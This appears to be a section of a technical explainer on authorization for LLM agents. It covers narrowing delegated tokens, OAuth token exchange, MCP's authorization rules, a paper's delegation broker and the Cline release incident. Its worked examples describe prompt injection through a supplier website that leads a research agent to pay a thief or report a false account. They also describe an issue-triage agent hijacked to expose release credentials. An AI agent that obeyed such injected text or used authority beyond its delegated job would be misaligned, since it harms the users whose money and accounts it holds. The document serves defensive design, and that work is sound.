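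One way to remove malicious content that has persisted is to restore the agent's stored state to a snapshot from before the agent read it. But an agent that handles email every day has few clean snapshots, and the content may have entered many sessions earlier. Restoring an older snapshot also loses more of what the user wanted the agent to remember. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that rollback becomes much harder when several agents share the memory.

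The alternative is to keep the notes with their origin labels. But if the new session loads an untrusted note, the model has read untrusted content again, so a fence would have to withdraw the payment tool, as before. The designer can keep such notes out of any session that has the tool, or load them and check every payment as TMA-NM does.

A reset must keep the user's own messages, including any cancellation. The invoice assistant can therefore start its new session with the user's request and an account number from the supplier register. The reset must also never return the gate's counters to earlier values, because an attacker could then replay an old list of messages with valid tags.

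## What happens to authority when one agent delegates to another?

A stranger's words can also reach the invoice assistant through another agent. Suppose that, before paying Bob, the assistant asks a research agent to check the supplier's website. The permission the assistant gives the research agent, usually as an access token, needs different rules from the text the research agent sends back.

Permission should only narrow. If $A_k$ is the authority of one agent and $N$ is the set of calls that the next agent's job requires, the next agent should receive

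$$A_{k+1} = A_k \cap N \subseteq A_k.$$

A message from one agent to another should carry the combined label of everything in the sender's context, as in FIDES. If the sender has read even one untrusted page, its message is untrusted, even if both agents belong to the same company.

### A research agent with a copied token and a narrowed one

The user asks the assistant to pay Bob's latest invoice if it is still unpaid and the supplier's website confirms the details. The assistant delegates these checks to the research agent, which reads the website and looks up the invoice's status in the payment service. The website contains injected instructions, and the research agent's model follows them.

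In one version of the system, the assistant gives the research agent a copy of its own token, which allows any payment from the user's account for a day. In the other, the research agent gets a new token that allows it to look up this one invoice for five minutes and works only with a key the research agent holds.

| What the research agent tries | With the copied token | With the narrowed token |
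|---|---|---|
| Pay a thief | The service pays | The service refuses |
| Read the user's other payments | The service returns them | The service refuses |
| Send the token to an attacker | The attacker can use it from any machine until it expires | The attacker can't use it without the key |
| Start a further agent | That agent can also make any payment | That agent can look up the same invoice at most |
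| Report a false account number to the assistant | Possible | Possible |

The last row shows why text needs a separate rule. The assistant still has the authority to pay, so if it uses the false account number, it pays the thief even though the research agent stayed within its permissions. Labels alone would not be enough either, because a research agent with the copied token can pay the thief without messaging the assistant.

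Someone also has to choose $N$. If the assistant's model decides what the research agent needs after reading Bob's email, an injection in the email can make it request every permission the assistant has. The new token would still follow the rule, because it is no broader than the old one, but it would give the research agent all of the assistant's permissions. It is safer to derive the research agent's permissions from the user's request or from a template for that kind of job.

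### What the assistant may do with the answer

The assistant's harness should treat the research agent's answer as untrusted, just like the website it came from. The harness can enclose the answer in delimiters that mark it as data, store it in a variable and show the assistant only the variable's name, or restrict it to yes or no.

A signature on the message would not change this, because it would prove only that the research agent sent the text. The label has to reflect what that agent had read.

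The rule also applies to instructions passed down the chain. An assistant that has read Bob's email may copy part of it into the research agent's task, and the research agent may treat the whole task as what the user wants. In the multi-agent tests of CaMeL, all the attacks that still succeeded worked this way. Sending the user's own words separately in authenticated form might help. The witnessed-request gate does this across a compaction, but Fei and colleagues did not test it between agents.

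### Recording who acts for whom

Most standards for passing on permission extend OAuth, which lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. An authorization server issues the program a token, and the service that holds the account checks the token.

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define how a program can trade one token for another. The request must include a token for the person on whose behalf the program is asking. It may include a second token for the program that will act, the service where the new token is to work, and the scope, a list of permitted kinds of access. After two exchanges, the research agent's token might contain:

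```
{
  "sub": "user",
  "aud": "payment-service",
  "scope": "invoice-status",
  "act": {
    "sub": "research-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
  }
}
```

The token lists the user as its subject, the research agent as the current actor, and the assistant as an earlier actor, so the payment service can distinguish the agent from the user.

The standard allows narrowing but does not require it. Jones and colleagues suggest using scopes and short lifetimes to limit abuse, but they let each authorization server decide whether to do so and whether to record both identities. They also make earlier actors "informational only", so a payment service that distrusts the assistant must not use its presence in the chain as a reason to refuse the call. The service has to decide from the token's main fields and the current actor.

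Exchanging a token also leaves the old one valid, and revoking the old one does not automatically revoke the new one. If the user revokes the assistant's access, the research agent may be able to continue until its own token expires. If the authorization server does not require programs to identify themselves, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others.

Different systems also record the delegation chain differently. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common format because existing specifications don't define a consistent one. It is an individual's draft and not yet a standard.

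### Permission for one payment to one account

A scope such as "payments" can't express the limit that the invoice assistant needs. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell) lets a program describe the access it wants in detail. In the paper's main example, the program asks to transfer 123.50 euros to a merchant at a stated account number. The authorization server shows the user these details and, if the user agrees, attaches them to the token. The payment service can then refuse a different amount or account.

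This puts an approval of exact arguments, like the one in Dongol's Call Approval agent, into the credential itself.

It is harder, however, to check that one detailed permission is narrower than another. With plain sets of calls, the test is whether $A_{k+1} \subseteq A_k$, but each service defines what the fields in a detailed request mean. Permission to write may include permission to read in one service but not in another. Lodderstedt and colleagues state that no standardized mechanism can compare two arbitrary requests, so each service needs its own comparison rules. A general-purpose broker between agents can't enforce narrowing on detailed requests without those rules.

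### Tokens bound to their holder

An ordinary OAuth token is a bearer token, which works for whoever presents it. Two extensions, DPoP and mutual TLS, tie a token to a cryptographic key. The program presenting the token has to prove with each request or connection that it holds the key, so an attacker who copies only the token can't use it.

Like masking a token with a proxy, this doesn't stop the research agent itself from misusing the token, because its harness proves possession of the key for every call the model outputs.

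### The Model Context Protocol's rules

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects many agents to their tools, and its July 2026 version contains the authorization rules these agents are most likely to encounter. *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) makes authorization optional and applies its rules to servers reached over the web. Programs that run on the user's own machine take credentials from their environment instead.

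If a server supports authorization, the agent's software must name that server when it requests a token. The server must check that the token was issued for it, and must not accept or pass on any other token. If a payment server needs to call a bank, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires it to get a separate token from the bank's authorization server. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons for the ban on forwarding tokens, including that the bank's logs could attribute the request to the wrong party and that an attacker who had broken into one service could use its tokens at others.

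These rules stop a token issued for one service from being used at another, but they don't stop the research agent in the example from using the assistant's copied token. That token was issued for the payment service, so it passes the check there.

Some MCP servers relay requests from many agents to an outside service under a single fixed identity. Once the user has approved that identity, the service may not ask for consent again, even if the next request comes from a different, malicious program. The relay would then be a confused deputy, so MCP requires it to obtain the user's consent for each program separately.

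MCP also has a procedure for widening permission. When a server refuses a call because the token's scope is too small, the agent's software should normally request a new token. If $S$ is the set of scopes it has requested before and $D$ the set the server now demands, it asks for

$$S' = S \cup D.$$

Letting an agent gain privileges during a run is practical for long jobs, which the Agentic AI Foundation points out may need more of them as new information becomes available. But an agent compromised by prompt injection can start the process just by attempting a forbidden call. Protection then depends on the authorization server, which may refuse the increase or ask the user. Silverlock's Trust Ratchet would rule out any increase in privileges during a run.

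Servers can also wrongly treat text as permission. The July version replaced protocol sessions with handles, which are identifiers for things like a shopping cart that the agent sends back as ordinary tool arguments. Messages between agents can contain handles, and the security guidance says that servers must not treat possession of a handle as authentication. It recommends tying each handle to a user. This prevents one user from accessing another user's cart, but it doesn't separate two agents that work for the same user.

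The Model Context Protocol's developers acknowledge that its support for delegation is unfinished. Their roadmap, which Soria Parra (2026) announced on 22 August in *The New MCP Roadmap*, makes agent identity a priority. According to the roadmap, authorization currently "assumes a person with a browser at consent time", but the caller is increasingly an agent that acts for an absent user or starts sub-agents that should have less authority than it has. The plans include finishing the DPoP specification and defining delegation through standard token exchange.

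### What a valid token proves

| Mechanism | What it can prove | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | The issuer let this agent act for this user at this service | The agent uses the permission for a stranger |
| Rich authorization request | Someone with authority approved these details | The details came from a forged document |
| Holder-bound token | The caller has the right key | An injection controls the caller |
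| MCP's audience check | The token was meant for this server | Another agent presents a copy |

None of these shows that the user wanted the action. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the authorization server identifies someone and what they were granted, and the MCP server checks whether the token is valid there and whether policy allows the call. A rich authorization request comes closest to showing what the user intended, but only if the user looked at the details and could tell that they were right.

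### The gaps found in *Delegation Without Trust*

*Delegation Without Trust*, dated 31 August 2026, examines what a multi-agent system would need to prevent an agent from exceeding its delegated authority, even if an attacker fully controlled that agent. Panduranga Sai Varma Dantuluri and Jyotirmoy Sundi, who wrote the paper, work for VotalAI, which sells a product for this purpose. They list eight requirements and compare them with four agent systems and nine standards.

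The table shows their ratings for MCP and the standards they consider sufficient for each requirement. Macaroons and Biscuit are tokens that let a holder add restrictions but never remove them. SPIFFE gives running programs their own identities and renews the keys automatically.

| Requirement | MCP | Standards that provide it directly |
|---|---|---|
| Authority traceable to a human grant | Partial | Token exchange, Macaroons, Biscuit |
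| Authority that only narrows at each hop | Absent | Macaroons, Biscuit |
| Credentials bound to their holder | Partial | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP |
| Short-lived credentials | Provided | OAuth 2.1, token exchange, SPIFFE and others |
| Automatic renewal of keys | Partial | SPIFFE |
| Revocation that reaches every checkpoint | Partial | None |
| A tamper-evident record of every action | Absent | None |
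| Decisions made outside the model | Partial | OAuth 2.1, Macaroons, Biscuit |

The other three systems, the agent frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, provided none of the eight by default. Their defaults also stopped none of four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that gains extra permissions, and a compromised sub-agent. MCP partly stopped the stolen token. Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model. For CrewAI and AutoGen they only inspected the code, and for MCP they only read the specification.

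The ratings involve judgement, and the paper is not fully consistent about them. The table above follows its comparison of the four systems, which rates MCP as having partial key renewal and revocation. Its comparison of standards places renewal and revocation outside MCP's scope. Both comparisons show that MCP lacks narrowing, which MCP's own roadmap also lists as missing.

Deployed MCP servers may be less secure than the specification. *Delegation Without Trust* cites *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026), which examined 7,973 live servers. More than 40% offered tools without authentication, and all 119 OAuth servers tested had at least one authentication flaw.

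### The broker and its tests

Dantuluri and Sundi combined the existing techniques in a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between the agents and their tools. In the example, it would work as follows:

1. The user's login produces a token that states what the assistant may do.
2. The assistant asks the broker for a token for the research agent. The broker issues one that is narrower and short-lived and that only the research agent can use.
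3. The research agent sends each tool call through the broker, which checks the token without consulting a model and records the chain of delegation.
4. If the user revokes the assistant's token, the broker also rejects the tokens derived from it.

The broker stopped all four threats and 11 attacks on its own design, and accepted none of 200,000 forged or altered tokens. In 2,000 random scenarios, a compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 actions in the simulated environment with a copied token, but only 1.5 on average with the broker's token. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds and each exchange about 5.4, which is negligible next to a model's response time.

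The average of 1.5 reflects the size of the jobs in the simulation, and a sub-agent with a larger job would reach more. The useful result is that its reach did not depend on how much else the environment contained. The 200,000 rejected tokens only check for programming errors, because guessing a valid signature is practically impossible.

The broker stops confused deputies only when their calls fall outside the delegated job. If the research agent's job included making payments to any account, the broker would let an injected payment through. The broker also relies on the agents' identities being genuine, which Dantuluri and Sundi report as an assumption of the design. In one test, an attacker who could present the victim's identity successfully used a stolen token.

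They have not tried the broker with a live model, built it into any of the frameworks, or released the code. The paper makes a good case that the parts for narrowing authority exist, but its tests don't cover how well people would choose the limits in practice.

### NIST's work on agent identity

In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on identity and authorization for software and AI agents, and invited comments until early April. The paper proposed a project to show how organizations could apply existing standards, including OAuth and MCP, to agents. Also in February, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced a wider initiative on standards for agents. The concept paper sets no requirements, so a company could not use it to certify that its agents delegate safely.

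### The Cline release that installed another agent

All these mechanisms assume that someone decides to delegate. In February 2026, an update to the command-line version of Cline, an open-source coding agent, installed a second agent, OpenClaw, that developers had not asked for. Cline reported that an unauthorized person had used a compromised publishing token to release the update, version 2.3.0, on npm, a public registry of software packages. The update was available for about eight hours, and people downloaded it roughly 4,000 times.

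About a week earlier, the security researcher Adnan Khan had shown publicly that an attacker could use text in a public issue to take over the AI agent that sorted Cline's issues, which could then expose the project's release credentials. Cline removed the agent, but a publishing token remained valid.

The authorization boundary failed at the registry, which accepted the release from whoever held the token. Cline revoked the token, published a clean version, and began publishing releases with short-lived credentials issued to its build system.

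OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and the release reportedly did not start its gateway, so the direct harm seems to have been small. But the installation ran with each developer's permissions, and an agent started from that account would normally have them too. The developers had decided to trust Cline but had made no decision about OpenClaw, and no token or log recorded that authority could now pass to it.
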